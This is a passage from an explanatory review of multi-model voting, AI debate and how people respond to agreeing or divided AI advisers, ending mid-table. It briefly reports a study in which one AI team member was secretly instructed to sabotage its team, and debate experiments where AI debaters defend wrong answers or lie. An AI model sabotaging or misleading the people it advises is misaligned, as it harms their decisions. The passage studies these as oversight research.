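Combining advisers works better when they are about equally good. Chen first tested all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models of mixed quality. On average, a panel's majority vote scored 10 points lower than its best member on hard questions and 2 points lower on easier ones. In a second test, limited to six models with similar scores, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated answers. On mathematics, where the different models had more errors in common, the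 advantage shrank to 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

### When advisers read one another's answers

The advisers described so far answer separately. In a debate among models, each adviser first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and reasoning and may revise its own. After one or more rounds, the final answers go to a vote. No person takes part, though "debate" can also refer to a different setup in which a human judge decides the outcome.

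A debate produces many more answers than a single consultation, and that alone can raise accuracy. Three advisers who answer in three rounds produce nine answers. A fair comparison allows a single model nine answers too, for example by asking it the same question nine times and taking the most common answer, a method called "self-consistency". Because a model's answers vary somewhat between attempts, the vote removes some of its random errors.

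In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared single answers, debate and voting using 23 small open models. On average over four tasks in arithmetic, mathematics and general knowledge, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, a debate 84.4% and a vote over nine separate answers 84.8%. Debate was clearly better than a single answer but no better than the vote, and it used 3.4 times as much text in total because the models had to reread one another's answers in every round.

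Other equal-budget tests had similar results. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), debate and self-consistency scored within 0.7 points of each other at six budgets. Both usually beat a single long chain of reasoning, by almost ten points in one case and almost nothing in another. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate over voting, with many wins offset by losses.

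Having models reconsider their own answers can take even less computation. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), several copies of a Qwen model revised their answers to hard mathematics problems without seeing one another's work. They scored 61.0% and used about 5,400 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). When the copies debated instead, they scored 58.8% and used about 18,200 tokens. On a set of difficult knowledge questions, one Ministral model told to work carefully and check its answer scored 70.0%, while a debate among copies of it scored 62.0%.

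Most of the accuracy gained from debate comes early. Ferreira and colleagues followed ten teams of mixed models, whose accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after the first, then stayed flat through the fifth. Long debates can also fail because the transcript fills the space a model has for text, and the model then returns an empty answer. Before Ferreira and colleagues fixed this problem, debate seemed to be 1.8 points less accurate than repeated sampling. Afterwards, the two were equally accurate.

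Giving the debaters different personas lowered their average score from 84.4% to 81.9%, and even three almost identical personas lowered the scores. This is a reason to test roles before relying on them. But many of the personas were deliberately strange, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and stronger models lost less, so the result doesn't settle whether a practical role such as citation checker helps a leading model.

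### Wrong majorities, repaired and created

The best argument for debate is that an adviser with the right answer can persuade a mistaken majority, which a vote never allows. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, teams of different models overturned a wrong first-round majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of one model. Mixed teams may simply have more members who disagree with the majority from the start, and so more chances to correct it.

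Even so, mixed teams did better without debate. Ferreira and colleagues compared debate in 80 three-model teams with a vote over nine separate answers from the same three models. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. Debate can have a high repair rate and still score lower because the rate covers only majorities that began wrong. Debate also spoils some answers that began right. Individual advisers switched from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. A vote over nine answers also has fewer wrong majorities to repair.

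More capable advisers are much better at resisting a wrong majority. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested models on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. When an adviser started a round in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. The strength of the individual models mattered most, and mixing different models gave a modest further benefit.

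Debate helped far more on these puzzles than in most other tests, raising the share of four-character puzzles that a team solved from 17% to 69%. One likely reason is that anyone can check a step in a logic puzzle, which gives a correct argument an advantage over one that is merely confident. Another possible reason is that the advisers discussed the characters one at a time, which let them reason at much greater length. Wu, Li and Li did not test a vote with the same amount of reasoning.

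A team with weak advisers can also be less accurate than its strongest member alone. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested teams drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On general academic questions, GPT-4o mini alone was right 82.6% of the time and Mistral only 34.0%. In a team of one GPT-4o mini and two copies of Mistral, the majority answer was right 65.8% of the time before debate and 58.8% after two rounds of debate.

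Advisers in these debates changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and they gave up a right answer most often when no other adviser agreed with it. Telling them they would score only for correct answers did not help. The models were small, and old by late-2026 standards, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current panels. Some mixed teams did gain from debate, though, especially in school mathematics.

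Agreeableness can make a team of AI advisers less accurate than its best member, even when the others know whom to trust. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four models survival exercises in which they had to rank 15 items by usefulness, for example after a yacht fire. One member received the experts' reasoning about every item. The teams still ranked the items worse than that member did alone, even after being told who the expert was. The transcripts show that this happened because members negotiated a middle position between the expert's ranking and their own, which they did more in larger teams.

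On academic tests, the teams fell short of their expert by 6.3% to 41.1%. But Pappu and colleagues defined the expert as whichever model did best on each question. No single adviser could match that standard, so the gap is larger than it would be against one fixed model. The teams' tendency to compromise also had an advantage, as it prevented most of the damage when one member had secret instructions to sabotage the team.

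A heated transcript also doesn't prove that the advisers tested one another's views. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate political and social questions that have no correct answer. The tone came largely from the instructions. The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet in more than 90% of comparisons, a model's final choice was the same as its first.

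### Choosing the advisers

For someone assembling a panel, the first thing to look for is accuracy on the kind of question at hand. Difference between the advisers comes second. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how the two combine. If two advisers accept false claims at rates p and q, and r is the correlation between these errors, then

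both accept a false claim = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Suppose two advisers each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.36. Both advisers will then accept the same 9.8% of false claims, and neither will warn the principal about them. Replacing one adviser with an equally good model from another family might lower r to 0.26, which would reduce that share to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but using advisers that each accept only 15% of false claims would reduce it to 6.8%.

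Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 open models. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which two models a person picks matters much more than whether they come from different families.

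Comparing how models write may be a better way to find advisers that differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file-compression program to compare the everyday writing of 38 models. If two models' replies to the same prompt compress much better together than apart, the replies share patterns of wording and structure. Panels of five that differed most on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other panels of equal ability. Right answers rose only slightly, so some of the avoided errors must have become questions without a majority. Choosing models whose replies differed in meaning did not reduce shared errors.

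The most direct check is to give the candidate models past questions with known answers and record which ones each model gets wrong. A principal can then drop any model much less accurate than the best, look for remaining models that get different questions right, and test the chosen panel on new questions. In *BioEVAL*, the best panel of five surprisingly included a tiny model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, which sometimes added a useful vote. But that panel was chosen in hindsight, and small trials can't confirm such subtle benefits, because an improvement of two percentage points on 50 past cases is only one more correct answer.

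Three to five advisers are usually enough, since adding more helped little in Kohli's test. They should answer separately before seeing each other's answers, and the principal should keep those initial answers, because agreement after a debate may only reflect conformity. If cost matters, *From Small to Large* suggests consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain, though this will miss the first model's confident mistakes.

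The right panel also depends on whether the principal can check the answers, for example by running a piece of code. A principal who can do so benefits from a panel like A above, because at least one adviser is always right even though the majority seldom is. If the principal can only count votes, panel B or the best single model is a better choice.

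## How people respond when AI advisers agree or disagree

A person who consults a panel of AI advisers can see how many gave each answer, but has to judge what the vote means. Unanimous advisers may all be right or may all have made the same mistake. A divided panel may mean that the question is hard, or only that one adviser made a mistake. The most detailed evidence on how people interpret these votes comes from the University of Tokyo experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba.

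### Panels of one, three and five

In the main part of the experiment, 260 of the 348 participants each made 50 predictions about income, reoffending or dating, with a randomly assigned panel of one, three or five equally accurate advisers. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average.

On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. On the dating task, the median scores were 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. On the reoffending task, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, although the difference on the dating task was close to significant (p = 0.064). With only 26 to 32 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

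How often people accepted a correction (RAIR) and how often they kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) varied a great deal with how the advisers voted. Neither differed significantly with panel size on any task.

### Unanimous and divided panels

| Advisers' vote | Income: RAIR / RSR | Reoffending: RAIR / RSR | Dating: RAIR / RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.32 |
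| 2–1 | 0.46 / 0.60 | 0.31 / 0.75 | 0.37 / 0.65 |
| 5–0 | 0.99 / 0.20 | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.44 |
| 4–1 | 0.80 / 0.51 | 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.62 |
| 3–2 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.22 / 0.84 | 0.24 / 0.67 |

When three advisers unanimously contradicted a wrong answer about income, people switched to the right one 90% of the time. But when the advisers unanimously contradicted a right answer, people kept it only 21% of the time. When the panel split 2–1, people accepted fewer than half of the majority's corrections but resisted 60% of its errors. The same trade-off between accepting corrections and resisting errors appeared on the other two tasks, where people followed the panel less overall.

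Whether unanimity helps therefore depends on how often the panel is right in the cases where it contradicts the person. On income, people who faced a unanimous panel of three that disagreed with them ended up right 57% of the time. Their rates of switching would produce roughly that result if the panel had been right in only half of these conflicts:

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.555

A panel's unanimous verdicts can be mostly right overall but little better than chance when a reasonably competent person disagrees with them, because everyone agrees on many of the easy cases. Consistent with this, unanimous advice from three advisers did not improve accuracy in judgments about income, although it did in judgments about reoffending and dating.

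Unanimity also made people more confident. On a scale from 0 to 6, average confidence about income rose from 3.90 to 4.41 after a 3–0 vote and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after a 2–1 vote. Tsuchiya and Baba report the ratings for right and wrong answers together, so we can't tell how much more confident people became when they were wrong.

### One dissenter or two

Social psychologists have long known that one dissenter can make people less likely to follow a majority. Tsuchiya and Baba found something similar with AI advisers. When people's answers about reoffending conflicted with the majority's, they switched to the majority's answer 67% of the time if all five advisers agreed, but 38% of the time if one dissented. On dating, the rate fell from 65% to 42%. On income, it fell less, from 88% to 74%, and that drop could be due to chance.

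Tsuchiya and Baba recommend that panels show minority views for this reason. However, although a single dissenter made people switch less often, they did not necessarily switch in the right cases. In the reoffending task, a dissenter cut RAIR from 0.68 to 0.35 without any detectable rise in RSR, and people's final accuracy in these conflicts fell from 67% to 37%. In the income task, accuracy rose from 56% to 75%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

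A 3–2 split was the least useful kind of advice. Accuracy improved after 2–1 and 4–1 votes on all three tasks, but did not change significantly on any of them after a 3–2 vote. Confidence in income predictions dropped from 3.79 to 3.17. Tsuchiya and Baba think that reconciling five almost evenly divided opinions confused people, and that this explains why five advisers were no better than one.

Another possibility is that people had little to gain from following the majority. A 3–2 vote is more common on hard cases, where the majority may be hardly more accurate than the person. Clearer presentation could help people who were confused by the split, but it wouldn't make the majority's advice more accurate.

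### People compared with the majority

Someone who ignored the profile and always copied a single adviser would have been right in 70% of cases. People with one adviser did about as well on income (70.6%) but worse on dating (64%).

With three advisers, people's accuracy should be compared with the majority's, which can be roughly estimated from the reliance averages. On the income task, people's final answers differed from the majority's in 11 of every 100 cases. Their RAIR and RSR imply that the majority was right in about 7 of those cases and the person in about 4. The majority was therefore about 2 percentage points more accurate, at roughly 76% compared with 73.7% for people. On the dating task, the same calculation gives about 75% for the majority, compared with 68% for people.

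These estimates are approximate because they combine averages across participants and assume that nobody abandoned an answer the majority confirmed. The same method gives 69% and 72% for the single advisers, close to their true accuracy of 70%. The estimates suggest that three advisers helped people mainly by giving them a better majority answer to follow, and that people would have done somewhat better if they had always followed it.

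Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to a council of chatbots. All the advisers were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations in one style. Participants read the advice one adviser at a time. The attention checks required more careful reading than most users give a chatbot, but also made each additional adviser more tiring. The participants were online workers in Japan with little experience of what they were judging, such as American incomes in about 1994. People may resist a panel more when it advises them on their own profession.

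### How often a good panel looks divided

AI advisers can split even when nothing has gone wrong, though a principal who sees the split might conclude that the panel has failed. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often such splits occur. Their model assumes, as Condorcet's theorem does, that K advisers answer a yes-or-no question independently and that each is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. They define visible dissent as a split with at least two advisers on each side, because one adviser's error can't account for it.

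visible dissent = 1 − q^(K − 1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K − 1) × (Kq + p)

The formula starts from certainty and subtracts the probability that at most one adviser is right and the probability that at most one is wrong. For five advisers who are each right 70% of the time:

at most one right = 0.3⁴ × (3.5 + 0.3) = 0.031

at most one wrong = 0.7⁴ × (1.5 + 0.7) = 0.528

visible dissent = 1 − 0.031 − 0.528 = 0.441

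A panel of this quality will look divided 44% of the time, even though its majority is right 84% of the time. If each adviser is right 90% of the time, the panel will look divided only 8% of the time. But visible dissent becomes more common as the number of advisers grows, however good they are. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet the principal still sees at least two dissenters in 61% of consultations.

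As a panel grows, both a correct majority and visible dissent become almost certain, and Sasahara and colleagues calculate which does so faster. If each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, each additional adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq) and the chance of a near-unanimous vote by roughly p. The two factors are equal at p = 0.8. If the advisers are less than 80% accurate, visible dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This happens at 6 advisers if each is right 60% of the time, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%, but never happens at 80% or above.

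The boundary is easy to misread because a panel can be divided and still have a correct majority. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, this happens in 89% of consultations. The boundary is also of little use for panels of three to five, which are too small to reach it unless the advisers are barely better than chance. For these panels, the useful result is the rate of visible dissent, because a principal can use it to estimate how many splits to expect.

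These mathematical results describe only votes. To predict how readers will react, Sasahara and colleagues add an assumption, the "monotone-response hypothesis", which they have not tested. It holds that a larger minority never makes the advice easier to reconcile, and that people who see more splits never become better at following correct majorities. In the Tokyo experiment, people followed divided panels less than unanimous ones. But going from three advisers, where visible dissent is impossible, to five, where it is common, did not significantly change RAIR on any task.

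### How much trust a split deserves

Being divided doesn't mean a panel has failed, but the size of the majority still matters. In the same model, the chance that the majority is right depends only on its margin d, the number of votes by which it leads:

probability that the majority is right = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d)

| Vote | Margin | Majority right, if each adviser is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
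| 2–1 or 3–2 | 1 | 70.0% |
| 8–6 | 2 | 84.5% |
| 3–0 or 4–1 | 3 | 92.7% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 98.6% |

The majority of a 14-adviser panel is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. A principal is therefore right to trust the panel less after an 8–6 vote. After a 3–2 vote, the principal knows no more than after hearing from one adviser, because two of the majority's votes cancel the two against it.

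By this standard, a 4–1 vote deserves as much trust as a 3–0 vote. But on all three tasks, participants in Tokyo accepted fewer corrections from a 4–1 majority than from a unanimous panel of three. On the reoffending task, they accepted 35% from the 4–1 majority and 54% from the unanimous panel. Tsuchiya and Baba did not test this comparison, and it involves different groups of people, but it suggests that one dissenting vote may influence people more than it should.

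Real questions also vary in difficulty, and a split is a sign that a question is hard. Sasahara and colleagues give an example in which each adviser is right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% on the other half, which still averages 70%. With five such advisers, a 3–2 majority is right only 56% of the time, because most 3–2 votes come from the hard half. Unanimous verdicts are right 95% of the time, compared with 98.6% if advisers were 70% accurate on every question. If the cases in Tokyo varied in a similar way, it isn't surprising that people gained nothing from 3–2 votes.

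### Agreement that means nothing

In the Tokyo experiment, unanimity was a sign of accuracy, so people had some reason to respond to it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes a test in which agreement did not indicate accuracy. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 made three assessments of each car, one from the photographs, one from the specifications and one from both together. All participants saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the other two.

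The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether the partial verdicts agreed or conflicted. Participants still treated agreement as a sign that the overall verdict was right. When the partial verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Their accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points, but only because they followed the AI more and it was right more often than they were.

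When the partial verdicts conflicted, displaying them barely changed how people responded to the advice. People followed right advice 69.4% of the time with the display and 68.8% without it, and rejected wrong advice 46.7% of the time with it and 46.2% without it. The conflict didn't predict errors in this experiment, so ignoring it was the correct response, whether or not participants knew that. They received no feedback that could have taught them how informative either signal was. The test also included only eight cars with wrong advice in each group.

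People do react to conflicting advice in other settings. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had people judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI model that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. Some also saw a second opinion. When it contradicted the AI, people followed the AI less, whether the AI was right or wrong. Sasahara and colleagues conclude that a second opinion improves reliance only if it doesn't object too often to correct answers. Participants in the used-car test had an overall verdict that had already settled the conflict, whereas people who saw two opposing opinions on a film review had to settle it themselves.

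A contradiction may be more useful when the reader can see what is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained statements that could not all be true. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had this flaw, so the effect may partly reflect those particular questions. Still, such an inconsistency gives the reader a specific reason to doubt an answer, which a 3–2 vote alone does not.

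### Several answers from one model

People can also approximate a panel of advisers by asking one model the same question repeatedly. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people, almost all university students, a single answer from GPT-4 and two sets of ten answers to the same question. They hoped the variation would remind people that a language model draws its words from a range of possibilities, and so discourage them from trusting it too much.

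Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between seeing one answer and seeing ten. With so few participants, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, but the interviews help explain why people might respond in opposite ways. After seeing conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, one participant decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". When the main answer to whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn stayed the same, one person said, "I wouldn't even check Google". Others saw variety as a strength. Someone who read ten answers about the invention of the light bulb took their differences as a sign that the model knew many facts.

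Ten matching answers show that the model will probably give the same answer again. Checking for this consistency helps identify questions on which the model is guessing, but a model can be consistently wrong. Sasahara and colleagues point out that people can't detect this from the pattern of votes, because a question the model gets wrong 80% of the time produces the same splits as one it gets right 80% of the time.

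Repeated answers from one model share most of their errors across different questions. In Chen's test, the errors had a correlation of 0.80. At that level, ten answers provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

### Group pressure or a judgment about evidence

People may follow a majority because they think it is probably right (informational conformity) or because they don't want to stand apart from it (normative conformity). In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same obviously wrong answer. They went along with the group in 37% of these trials.

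It is less clear that machines can exert this kind of pressure. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews attempts to repeat Asch's experiment with robots. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity, but Salomons and colleagues, who used a different task, found some. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) reports that people felt more pressure to fit in when talking with several AI agents than with one. When asked what had influenced their opinions, however, only 3% of those who talked with one agent mentioned pressure, compared with 12% of those who talked with three and 20% (six people) of those who talked with five. Some of those six said they felt excluded by the agents.

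Participants in the Tokyo study seem to have followed the AI more because they treated its opinions as evidence than because they felt pressured. When they rated how much pressure they felt from the AI on a scale from 0 to 6, no group averaged above 1.6. Some did report pressure, including one who wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring". Another described simply counting the votes. Tsuchiya and Baba argue that both evidence and pressure played a part, because people who felt more pressure or thought the AI more intelligent also tended to follow it more. However, only 3 of the 18 correlations they tested were significant, and about one would be expected by chance.

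In a follow-up with the remaining 88 participants, the advisers had human faces, names and a conversational tone. This should have increased deference if people were mainly worried about standing apart from a group, but it had no detectable effect on accuracy or reliance. A decision-maker who follows a panel because its agreement seems convincing needs to know how reliable that agreement is as evidence, and making the advisers seem less human won't provide this information.

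### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement means less when advisers rely on the same evidence, but people often overlook this, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which people were as confident in a conclusion when several sources all drew on one original source as when the sources were independent.

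Suppose a manager knows that one in five products of a certain kind succeeds, which makes the odds 1 to 4. A customer survey then comes back positive, a result three times as likely for a product that will succeed as for one that will fail. The odds become 3 to 4, a 43% chance of success, and the manager decides against the launch. An AI adviser then recommends the product based on the same survey. If the manager treats this recommendation as new evidence and multiplies the odds by three again, the chance of success appears to be 69%. Doing the same for a second adviser who has read the survey raises it to 87%. The true chance is still 43%, because both advisers relied on a survey the manager had already taken into account.

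*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models one person working with one AI, where the person assumes the AI's evidence is independent of their own. The assumption does no harm if it is true. As the evidence overlaps more, the AI has less to add, and the person gives the shared evidence too much weight.

A better AI adviser can lead to worse decisions. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* that a worker who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can become less accurate when a more capable AI replaces a weaker one. The worker gives more weight to the better AI's advice, and therefore also to the shared evidence, which they have already counted. They add that people who trust AI too little may be partly protected, because their distrust offsets this double counting. If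 so, increasing users' trust in a panel of AI advisers could worsen their decisions unless they also learned about the overlap.

The vote alone is a poor guide to how much evidence the advisers share. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers were visibly divided in 95% of cases, and all 14 were wrong about once in 20 million. Moderately correlated advisers were divided in 63% of cases and unanimously wrong about once in 66. The correlated panel would therefore look more united to the person it advises, even though that person would have less reason to believe it.

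Different language models can easily rely on the same evidence, because they learn from much of the same text and may find the same article when they search the web. A reader who sees three answers with different wording and different company names has few clues that they are based on one source. It can help to ask each adviser what evidence it used, and then count the separate pieces of evidence instead of the advisers.

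### When to follow a unanimous panel

It can still be reasonable to follow a unanimous panel. Kohli's nine models were right about 91% of the time when they were unanimous, far more often than their majority was overall. For a person with no knowledge of the subject, such a panel is the best guide available. Participants in Tokyo who followed unanimous advice on reoffending and dating became more accurate, even though they also accepted most of the panel's errors on one task and nearly half on the other.

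A person who knows something about a question has to weigh that knowledge against the panel's verdict. Suppose unanimous verdicts on a certain kind of yes-or-no question are right 91% of the time, or odds of about 10 to 1. Someone who is 80% sure of the opposite answer has odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is independent of the panel's, the combined odds are 10 to 4 in the panel's favour, so the panel has about a 71% chance of being right and the person should switch. Someone who is 95% sure, with odds of 19 to 1, should keep their answer, which has a 66% chance of being right. Someone who treated the panel's nine models as independent of one another would put the odds in its favour at about 10,000 to 1 and would switch in both cases.

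The calculation is accurate only if both confidence levels are. People are often overconfident, and a panel's average accuracy includes many easy questions on which nobody would have disagreed with it. People who use the same panel regularly can get a better estimate by recording the cases in which it unanimously contradicted them and checking later who was right. If the panel was right in only about half of those cases, as the income predictions in Tokyo suggest can happen, its unanimity is a reason to reconsider the decision but not to defer to the panel.

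## Whether hearing AI advisers argue both sides corrects mistakes

In a debate, two AI advisers argue for opposing answers, and a human judge weighs their reasons. Counting advisers' votes doesn't help when they have all made the same mistake, and it helps little when they split 3–2. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

One reason to expect debate to help is that it could counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone with a mistaken view who consults a single adviser may hear only arguments for that view. In a debate between two opposing answers, one adviser always argues against that view.

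### Why the truth might have an advantage

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a person picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each agent for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

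The main example in "AI Safety via Debate" is a choice of holiday. One agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The person leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first agent says the person's passport won't arrive in time. The other agent replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when neither agent has a reply that would change the person's mind. The person has to judge only the point that settles the agents' disagreement, rather than every fact about the two places.

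In principle, this method can settle questions far too large for the judge to work through. Suppose one agent, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below one million, and her opponent, Bob, objects. Alice must then give separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of these is wrong too, and Bob picks that half to be split next. After about 20 halvings, one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

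Most practical questions don't break down so neatly. An argument that combines several weak pieces of evidence has no single step that settles it, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people often find such arguments hard to judge. They also worry that people may side with whichever agent confirms their existing beliefs. Their experiment couldn't test this because the judge was an image-recognition program. Given six random pixels of a handwritten digit, the program identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, it chose the honest agent's answer 88.9% of the time.

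### Early experiments with people

The first tests with human judges were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about science-fiction stories. Other people then had 90 seconds with a story to choose between two answers. They did better when they also saw short passages the writers had picked out, but adding the arguments did not help further. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counterarguments, and people still did no better.

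In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the stories but could question the debaters for as many rounds as they wanted, though each round slightly lowered their score. The debaters, many from New York University's debate team, could show the judges verified quotations. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single consultant argued for one answer. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the figures were 78% and 80%, which did not differ significantly. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges still got 87% of the questions right when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did.

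AI debaters did better a year later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), where GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a model selected the most persuasive. People were right 60% of the time when they saw only the questions and possible answers, 78% of the time after consultancy and 88% after debate. People who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript.

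Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were, this time with AI judges. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Being more persuasive helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer.

### Debates about science and technology

In those experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judges couldn't see. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on real facts that most people don't know. They collected 507 judgments in five experiments covering ten scientific and technological developments. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The right answer was that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The wrong answer was that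 it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single adviser, which defended either the right or the wrong answer. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 in the debate group.

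The gain from debate looks large partly because the debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. It finished not much above 50%, and its final lead over the consultancy group could easily be due to chance. The changes in individual answers are better evidence for debate. After reading a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only 4 did the reverse. After consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

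Two more groups read debates in the same way before a discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 percentage points, but neither gain was statistically significant. The average gain across all three groups was about 10 points, so the main group's 16-point gain may overstate the benefit.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. After a debate about the supersonic ban, for example, a participant might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% on the original question before the debate to 58.4% on the related question afterwards. The final score is almost the same as the main group's, which suggests that people learned something about the topic as a whole. But the rise was not significant, and with 89 participants, the true difference between the two groups could be more than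 10 points in either direction.

Combining several people's judgments gave the highest scores. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised the final figure to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy. In groups that talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, it was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% afterwards. An organisation making an important decision might therefore have several people read the same debate and vote separately.

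Debate improved accuracy less reliably when the judges were AI models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An AI chair that reads a debate and picks the winner may therefore not benefit from it as a person would.

### People with opposing beliefs

Probably few participants in that study had strong feelings about supersonic flight. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm views. They asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about it were true. Experts had determined the correct answers by checking the claims against journal articles. GPT-4o played the advisers and cited sources, and participants could ask it questions.

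Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies, in which people heard from a single adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points for both sceptics and people with mainstream beliefs. After consultancy, sceptics were 5 points more accurate, while people with mainstream beliefs were more than 7 points less accurate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore much larger for people with mainstream beliefs (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not significant).

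The number of people who changed their minds in each direction helps explain the benefit. The COVID-19 figures in this table are for participants with mainstream beliefs.

| Study and format | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
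| COVID-19, debate | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |
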